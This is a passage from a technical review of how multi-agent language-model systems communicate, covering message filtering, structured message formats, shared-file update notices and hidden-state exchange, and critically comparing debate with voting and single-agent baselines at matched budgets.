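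With GPT-4 agents, the auction system used 6.25 million tokens on GSM8K. If that total covers one pass through the roughly 1,300 test questions, the average is about 4,800 per question. Xie and colleagues measured only 1,392 for a three-round debate on the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 70B, so the auction may save tokens only when compared with systems that use unusually many.

### Passing on only the messages that differ

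A system can also let every agent answer but pass on only some of the replies. *Cut the Crap* introduced an early method of this kind, AgentPrune, which removes redundant communication between agents. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a filter agent reads all the replies and the majority's answer after each round. It identifies by number the replies that differ most from one another and from the majority, and the system passes those on unchanged. If two of three agents answer 117 and one answers 124, an agent that gave 117 may see only the reply in favour of 124. Agents also see each reply's confidence level and the answer that won the last vote.

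The filter removed 23% to 32% of the messages with eight agents and 6% to 32% with four. It made the debate 3% to 14% slower because the agents had to wait for it.

Nguyen and colleagues count messages, not tokens, and the filter itself has to read every reply. If all replies are equally long, four agents that read each other in full read 12 replies per round. If the filter removes 32% of these, the agents read about 8 and the filter reads 4, so the group saves nothing. With eight agents, the same rate cuts the total from 56 replies to about 46, an 18% saving. The filter therefore saves tokens only in larger groups.

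The effect on accuracy is clearer. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for groups of four agents, with each group running on one small open model.

| Model | Vote on first answers | Full debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

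Filtered debate beat the vote with every model, but it used at least twice as many calls and its lead is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues ran two rounds of each debate and reported the better one, which favours debate because the vote produces only one result. They also repeated the experiments with agents that read messages from only some of the others. This change can't affect the vote, which involves no messages, yet the vote's average with Qwen2.5-1.5B was 52.4% in those runs, 2.5 points higher than before. Filtered debate's lead over the vote with the three larger models was similarly small, at 1.1 to 2.7 points.

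### Sending actions, states and results

Agents can leave their deliberation out of messages instead of dropping whole messages. In the fixed-budget model, a shorter message always conveys less of what the sender knows, so it matters which part the sender omits. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) proposes PACT, in which each message has three parts: the action the sender has taken or wants from the recipient, the evidence for it, and the result. In the choice between the Mill and the Hall, agent A might write that it has checked access to the Hall, that the floor plan shows a ramp, and that the Hall is step-free. Agent A can reason at any length before writing this, but the other agents never read that reasoning.

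Huang and colleagues tested PACT with Qwen3 models in two arrangements. In the first, two agents each held half of the evidence for a question. In the second, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked on the same question in turn. The results below are for the 32B model. The scores for divided evidence measure how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Task | Debate | Same agents, full messages | PACT |
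|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, divided evidence | 60.3 with 12,258 tokens | 50.1 with 8,857 | 61.5 with 4,821 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, divided evidence | 58.7 with 9,467 | 46.4 with 7,300 | 61.3 with 4,039 |
| Four benchmarks, agents in turn | 73.6% with 99,676 | 68.0% with 32,762 | 73.7% with 19,083 |

When the agents worked in turn, PACT matched debate with about a fifth of the tokens. Much of that saving comes from making fewer calls, since the debate had four agents answering in three rounds and PACT made four calls in total. The comparison with full messages better isolates the effect of message content. PACT used 42% fewer tokens than full messages with the 32B model, 20% fewer with the 14B model and 10% fewer with the 8B model, and it was more accurate with all three.

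Huang and colleagues did not compare PACT with a plain vote, which counts several separate answers. A vote would be an obvious alternative when the agents work in turn on the same question. On one set of competition problems, AIME 2025, debate was about 3 points more accurate than PACT with every model.

Cutting too much from a message can lower scores and increase token use. When Huang and colleagues removed the action and the evidence from messages, leaving only the result, the 8B model's score on HotpotQA fell from 69.9 to 64.3 and token use rose by 12.9%. In an earlier test, agents that passed on only their work product, such as a plan or a retrieved fact, took more turns than other agents and used about three times as many tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that these messages lacked the cues agents need to know when to stop.

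They also applied the format to two coding tools running Qwen3-14B on SWE-bench Verified. With SWE-agent, it halved the input tokens, and the number of solved tasks fell from 128 to 121 out of 500. With OpenHands, the number solved rose from 97 to 115. Total token use rose by about 6%, so the 10.3% fall in tokens per solved task came entirely from solving more tasks. SWE-agent is a single agent, and the format saved tokens by trimming the agent's own earlier messages, so it can also reduce the tokens in a long history written by one agent.

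### Sending shared files only when they change

In long projects, agents may reread shared files more often than one another's messages. Parakhin considers a system that puts the full text of every shared file into every agent's prompt at every step. Five agents sharing one 8,192-token plan over 50 steps would use about 2 million tokens to reread it, even if the plan changes only a few times.

Computer processors solved a similar problem decades ago. Each processor keeps its own copy of data from a shared memory, and when one of them changes the data, the others receive a short notice that their copies are out of date. They fetch the new version only if they need it. Parakhin applies the same rule to agents and files. For $n$ agents working for $S$ steps, with $W$ changes to each file, the share of tokens saved is at least

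$$1 - \frac{n+W}{S}.$$

Four agents that work for 40 steps and change each file twice therefore save at least 85%. In Parakhin's simulations with three files, agents saved 95.0% when they rarely changed the files and 84.2% when about half of their actions were changes.

These percentages overstate what a real system would save. The simulation counts only the tokens needed to deliver a file and none when an agent reuses an up-to-date copy, but a language model processes its whole prompt at every call. If four agents keep three files of 4,096 tokens each in their prompts for 40 steps, they process nearly 2 million tokens of files, as many as if the files were resent at every step. Caching would make most of those tokens cheaper, but they would take up just as much context space. The simulation also ran no language models, so it provides no evidence about accuracy and no comparison with voting.

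Parakhin replies that modern agents keep only a file's name in the prompt and open the file when they need it. Such an agent saves tokens on every step where it doesn't open the file, even without notices about changes. The notices help agents avoid reopening unchanged files and working from outdated copies.

### Sending hidden states instead of words

All these methods still send text. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and researchers have begun to let agents exchange these directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works on this latent communication up to July 2026.

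A model writes each token by turning its hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picking one and discarding the rest. If an agent gives 595 a probability of 0.6 and 225 a probability of 0.3, the message "595" doesn't show that 225 was a serious alternative. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of a hidden state at more than 40,000 bits.

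That comparison overstates the advantage, since most of those bits may be irrelevant to the task. A model also computes its hidden state from the text it has read and written, so by the data processing inequality the state cannot contain more information about the answer than that text. A hidden state can still convey details or uncertainty that a short message would omit, and it can save the recipient from repeating the sender's computation.

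Liu distinguishes three main kinds of content that agents can send:

- **Embeddings** are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input. A method called CIPHER sends an average of the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so 225 would still contribute to the message.
- **Hidden states** come from later stages of the model's computation and reflect more of its reasoning.
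- **Cached activations**, known as the KV cache, are the numbers a model stores for every token it has processed so that it need not process them again. A recipient can continue from the sender's cache as if it had read the same text.

An agent that receives numbers from inside another agent's model must be able to interpret them. Two copies of one model can exchange these numbers directly, and 12 of the 18 works assume this arrangement. Different models usually need a trained translator, because their lists of numbers can represent different things even when the lists are the same length. Agents also need access to the model's internals, so most of these methods work only with open models that the developer runs.

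Latent communication doesn't always save time either. Cached activations take up far more data than the text they represent, so sending them is faster only if

$$\frac{D}{v} + h < w,$$

where $D$ is the amount of data, $v$ is the speed of the connection and $w$ is the time that writing and reading the text would have taken. The remaining term, $h$, is the time needed to set up the transfer, translate the data and insert it into the recipient's computation. Sending 100 megabytes at 1 gigabyte per second takes 0.1 seconds, for example, which may be longer than the recipient would need to read a short message.

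Liu concludes that results so far depend on the setting. The same method can save time on long texts when both agents run on one machine, but add time when prompts are short or the network is slow. Liu does not rank the methods, because the studies use different models, hardware, text lengths and definitions of delay. Sending more information doesn't always help, since a full cache can give worse results than a smaller one if the two agents' models don't match.

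Latent messages also have a major disadvantage compared with text, because people can't read them. A developer can find the wrong fact in a written message, but a corrupted or outdated cache can influence later answers without leaving any readable trace. Liu cites evidence that checks on the visible text can miss tampering with the cache. One compromise is to send a short written statement with the hidden state and link the two so that neither can be altered in transit. This protects against outside interference, but it doesn't guarantee that the statement matches what the hidden state conveys.

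## Comparisons at equal budgets and across studies

Reducing the number of tokens in a debate doesn't show that the agents' messages were worth sending. To test that, researchers must compare the debate with agents that use the same resources but don't communicate.

Many papers compare debate between agents with a single answer. Five agents that debate for two rounds write ten answers, and the most common of several answers is often more accurate than a single one, even if the agents never communicate. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a group did better because it made more attempts, used more computation or communicated.

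Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages Choi and colleagues' results over two models and seven benchmarks. A single run scored 67.0% and a two-round debate among five agents scored 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote on the agents' first answers scored 74.7%, about 3 points more than the debate.

The apparent gain has two parts:

$$p_{\text{debate}} - p_{\text{single}} = \underbrace{(p_{\text{debate}} - f)}_{\text{communication}} + \underbrace{(f - p_{\text{single}})}_{\text{extra computation}},$$

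where $f$ is the highest accuracy that any method without communication could reach on the debate's budget. Nobody can measure $f$ directly, but the vote sets a minimum for it, because it uses only part of that budget. In this case $f$ is at least 74.7%, so extra computation is worth at least 7 points and communication costs at least 3.

### Four kinds of baseline

PACE sorts comparisons by what the group has to beat:

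| Category | Baseline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | One answer, with the model always choosing the likeliest next token | Du and colleagues' test on MMLU, which comes close to this |
| B | Several independent answers, with no resource matched | Choi and colleagues' vote |
| C | A single agent under the same limit on a stated resource | Kim and colleagues' limits on iterations |
| D | Accuracy over a range of budgets, read at the group's own cost | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's voting curve on MMLU-Pro |

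The letters describe designs and don't rank them. A category C comparison that matches reasoning tokens may leave money and time unmatched, for instance.

A comparison supports crediting a group with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the stated resource. It rules out a gain if the baseline did at least as well without using more. Suppose a debate scores 70% with 20,000 tokens. If a vote scores 71% with 5,000 tokens, the debate has no advantage. If the vote scores 68% with 5,000 tokens, the question stays open, because a larger vote might catch up. If the vote scores 68% with 20,000 tokens, the debate has beaten that vote, although another method without communication might still beat the debate.

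Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to state, before they see the results, which resource they will hold equal across systems, since they could otherwise choose the one that makes their system look best. The rule does not account for uncertainty in the scores, so a small lead still needs a margin of error.

### One agent and several under the same thinking limit

In April 2026, Tran and Kiela tested their prediction, based on the data processing inequality, that a single agent making full use of its context does at least as well as a team. They limited thinking tokens, the tokens a system uses for reasoning before its final answer. The tasks were multi-hop questions from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. Such questions require a chain of facts. For example, to name the capital of the country where a novelist was born, a model must first identify the birthplace and then the country.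 The published prompts contain no source documents, so every agent had the same information.

The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70B version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. A single agent received the whole thinking allowance in one call. In a "longer thinking" version, the prompt also told it to weigh several interpretations of the question first. Five kinds of team divided the same allowance:

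- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into steps, each agent completes one and passes on its output, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtasks:** agents work on separate parts of the question in parallel.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and revise them, and a judge model picks one.
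- **Ensemble:** agents answer separately, and a judge model picks one.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the four models and two benchmarks.

| Thinking limit (tokens) | Single | Single, longer thinking | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
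| 1,000 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The ordinary single agent had the highest average at every limit from 500 tokens up. It led the best team by 3 points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.3 at 10,000.

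The teams caught up partly by using more thinking tokens, because the single agent often stopped well below the limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen used an average of 1,307 on FRAMES when it worked alone, 4,061 in a debate and 5,571 in an ensemble. By the PACE rule, this difference strengthens the evidence for the single agent where it did at least as well as the teams, and weakens the evidence for teams where they did better. Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the ordinary single agent on MuSiQue at all six limits, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens, but its reported use of thinking tokens was three times as high. The longer-thinking prompt raised the single agent's score to 45.5%.

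The teams' clearest success, at a limit of 100 tokens, is also doubtful. Models can barely reason with so few tokens, and Gemini can exceed the limit. On FRAMES, a debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.9% with 317 reported thinking tokens, while the single agent scored 36.8% with 84. With the two open models, which kept to the limit, debate's average lead was about 2 points instead of 8.

Tran and Kiela didn't count the tokens that agents spent reading one another's messages, which favours the teams. They also didn't test majority voting, and a single long answer isn't always the best method without communication. Bertalanič and Fortuna told one agent to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with this prompt and used 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% and used 17,401. On GSM-Hard, the same prompt scored 43.5%, well below both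 debate and repeated self-correction.

The reasoning records suggest why the sequential team did worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent correctly answered 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and only the team correctly answered another 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the answer but sometimes misled it. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

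### When damage to the reasoning favours a team

Tran and Kiela also predicted that a single agent's advantage shrinks when it has trouble using its context. To test this, they let Qwen3 reason within a 1,000-token limit, damaged the text of that reasoning, and then had the model answer from the damaged text. They compared a single agent with the sequential team on MuSiQue.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
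|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% replaced | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The team overtook the single agent under heavy replacement and heavy masking, and led by 0.3 points when half the words were missing. The team's accuracy hardly changed with the damage, while the single agent's fell. A plausible reason is that the program damaged each agent's private reasoning but not the short outputs the agents passed on, so those outputs preserved intermediate results.

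The leads under masking and deletion are small enough to be chance. Tran and Kiela's published intervals, which suggest more certainty, look too narrow. With 1,175 questions, a score of 26% should have a margin of about 2.5 points either way, but their interval runs from 26.0% to 27.1%.

The experiment had no documents, and the damaged text was the model's own. It therefore also differs from the situation that most interests developers, in which an agent overlooks something in a long or confusing document. The experiment supports the general idea that a team can be more robust, but it doesn't show that splitting a long file among agents helps.

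### The PACE audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these distinctions to the published tables of nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Choi and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues. A fourth, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested teams whose structure a program designs. A fifth, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), compared several methods over a range of budgets. The other four are *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues), *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues), *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang and colleagues) and *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke and colleagues).

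Together they include 516 configurations, each a multi-agent system run with one model on one benchmark. The last column below is the average accuracy of the multi-agent systems minus that of the sampled or budget-matched baseline.

| Study | What the baseline shared with the system | Configurations | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Limit on thinking tokens | 96 | −0.7 |
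| Kim and colleagues | Limit on iterations | 18 | −4.2 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Nothing, but costs are known | 107 | −4.1 |
| Choi and colleagues | Number of first answers | 14 | −3.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | At most 16 answers | 42 | −2.1 |
| Smit and colleagues | Nothing reported | 28 | −2.1 |
| Ke and colleagues | Nothing reported | 29 | −7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing matched | 180 | −7.3 |
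| Wunderlich and colleagues | Roughly equal computation | 2 | +2.0 |

There are 474 comparisons with a sampled or matched baseline, excluding those from Wunderlich and colleagues, whose design falls in category D. Multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below the baseline and failed to beat it in 74% of these comparisons. Many of the differences are small. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that the systems were clearly worse in 171 comparisons and clearly better in 35, and that 268 were too close to call.

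The studies report both a single answer and a sampled baseline for 318 comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 of them, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the sampled baseline. In 38 of the 53, the original lead was within the margin of error. Sampling raised the single model's accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, so some wins were bound to disappear however the agents communicated. These results show that a single answer is a weak baseline, but they don't measure how messages between agents affect accuracy.

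Applying the PACE rule to each configuration rules out a gain in 356 cases, credits a gain in 51 and leaves 109 undetermined. Of the 51 gains, 32 come from Tran and Kiela. Since the agent teams in that study often used more thinking tokens under the shared limit, some of those gains should probably count as undetermined too.

Teams trailed sampled baselines by an average of 5.1 points but resource-matched ones by only 1.2. This difference doesn't show that matching resources makes teams look better, because the matched group contains just two studies, and Tran and Kiela supply 96 of its 114 comparisons. Tran and Kiela used different tasks from the other studies and compared teams with one long chain of reasoning rather than a vote.

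### Results in favour of several agents

Wunderlich and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the audit. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and estimated each method's running time from the operations and memory transfers it needs. A single answer per question scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that computation, the best voting setup scored 68.7%, the best debate setup 70.0% and the best "mixture-of-agents" setup 71.4%.

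In a mixture-of-agents, several agents answer separately, and each agent in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own. A final call combines the last layer's answers. The best version had three layers of five agents, all copies of the same model, for 16 calls in total. Unlike debaters, the agents read only the previous layer's answers, so their prompts don't keep growing.

Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is larger than either method's lead over the vote. Wunderlich and colleagues also compared each method's best score from many settings tried on the same questions, which favours methods with more settings to try. They report similar patterns on another benchmark and with a smaller model. But in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro with Llama 3.1 8B, a two-layer mixture scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. The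 choice of model mattered more than any of these methods in Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, where no arrangement of 8B agents reached 53%.

The largest gain in the audit comes from a human-designed team of agents. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 questions about investors and a month of share prices, such as which investor could first have reached a given profit. GPT-5 scored 57.0% when it took a vote over five answers and 96.5% with the designed team, at a similar cost. One agent in the team works out the structure of the question. For each investor, another agent extracts the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. An ordinary program runs these pairs in parallel and compares their results to find the answer.

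This shows that dividing a task well can help far more than sampling, but the team's advantage can't all come from messages. The program coordinates the work and makes the final comparison without error, and the voting agents didn't have that help. A fairer test would let a single agent use the same program to work through the investors one at a time. The team's advantage also depended on the model. Teamwork raised GPT-OSS-120B's score only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and it didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic.

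Ke and colleagues' MAS-Orchestra, a system that learns to choose among team designs, beat a sampled baseline by 8.9 points in its original paper. In later tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues, it trailed the baseline used there by 2.4 points. The two papers share authors but use different models and benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the change reflects the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that debates mixing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.1 70B beat the two models' average single-answer score by 1.5 to 4.2 points. They didn't compare these debates with a vote over both models' answers, so the gain may come from combining the models rather than from the discussion.

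### How much the average can bear

The average of −4.2 points may not apply to multi-agent systems beyond these studies. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol. Researchers who suspect that debate is overrated are more likely to test it against a strong baseline, so the studies that qualify for such an audit may be biased against debate. Researchers who introduce a system, however, have reasons to choose weak baselines.

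The audit's results also depend on which data it took from each study. From Kim and colleagues, it uses only the SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench results, omitting the financial benchmark on which their teams did best. Its main figures for Tran and Kiela cover only the sequential and debate designs. Excluding the sequential design changes their average from −0.7 to +0.2, so the finding that all eight study averages are negative depends on counting that design as a team.

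The 474 comparisons share only 149 baselines, so they provide much less independent evidence than 474 separate comparisons would. If a baseline scores high by chance, every system compared with it looks worse. Jwalapuram and colleagues' baseline scores are probably also too high because their table reports the best of several runs for each baseline. Zhang and colleagues supply more than a third of the configurations, and without those configurations the average deficit shrinks to 2.9 points.

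Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between studies. The pooled effect stays negative when any one study is left out, but it becomes indistinguishable from zero if errors within each study are strongly correlated. Under this model, if the baseline in a new study scored 50%, a multi-agent system could plausibly average anywhere from 37% to 53%.

More sampling and better statistics would still not isolate the effect of communication, because the systems also differ from their baselines in roles, planning and how they choose an answer. Some hardly communicate. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 workflows produced by AFlow, a program that searches for good team designs, and found that half only ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In another system, DyLAN, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. A poor result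 for such a system is evidence against adding its complexity, but only weak evidence about whether messages help agents that have useful information to share.

### Comparisons outside the audit

Later tests mostly agree with the audit where agents share their information. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates of three agents over three rounds. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Compared with a vote over nine answers, debate was no better on GSM8K and MMLU, and 2.3 points worse on CommonsenseQA. Both methods used nine calls, but the vote used fewer tokens because the debaters also read a growing transcript. Teams that mixed models overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model, but these corrections didn't give debate an advantage over the vote.

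*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) extends the comparison to tasks in which agents act in a simulated environment. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, a single agent scored 0.245 and a team 0.185, a difference that could be due to chance. The team did not beat the single agent on household tasks in ALFWorld either.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the debate protocol, which partly answers the sceptics. In four of the six pairs of models they tested on error detection, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone. Their collaborative version, ColMAD, was the only protocol with a higher average score than the stronger model alone. Averaging the two protocols would hide both results. The audit lists ColMAD as a hypothesis for future tests and doesn't include its scores.

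Other exceptions involve conditions that the audit barely covers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) notes that although several studies with matched budgets favour voting over discussion, one found the opposite when each agent had its own context. *CuriousTogether* (2026) divides each method's score by the tokens it used. One agent was the most efficient on two question-answering benchmarks, while groups were the most efficient at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. Dividing by tokens usually favours the method that uses fewer of them, so the groups' advantage is notable, but it depends on how the researchers scored the writing. A majority vote can't combine stories, so a fair baseline for such tasks would have one model read several independent drafts and write the final version.
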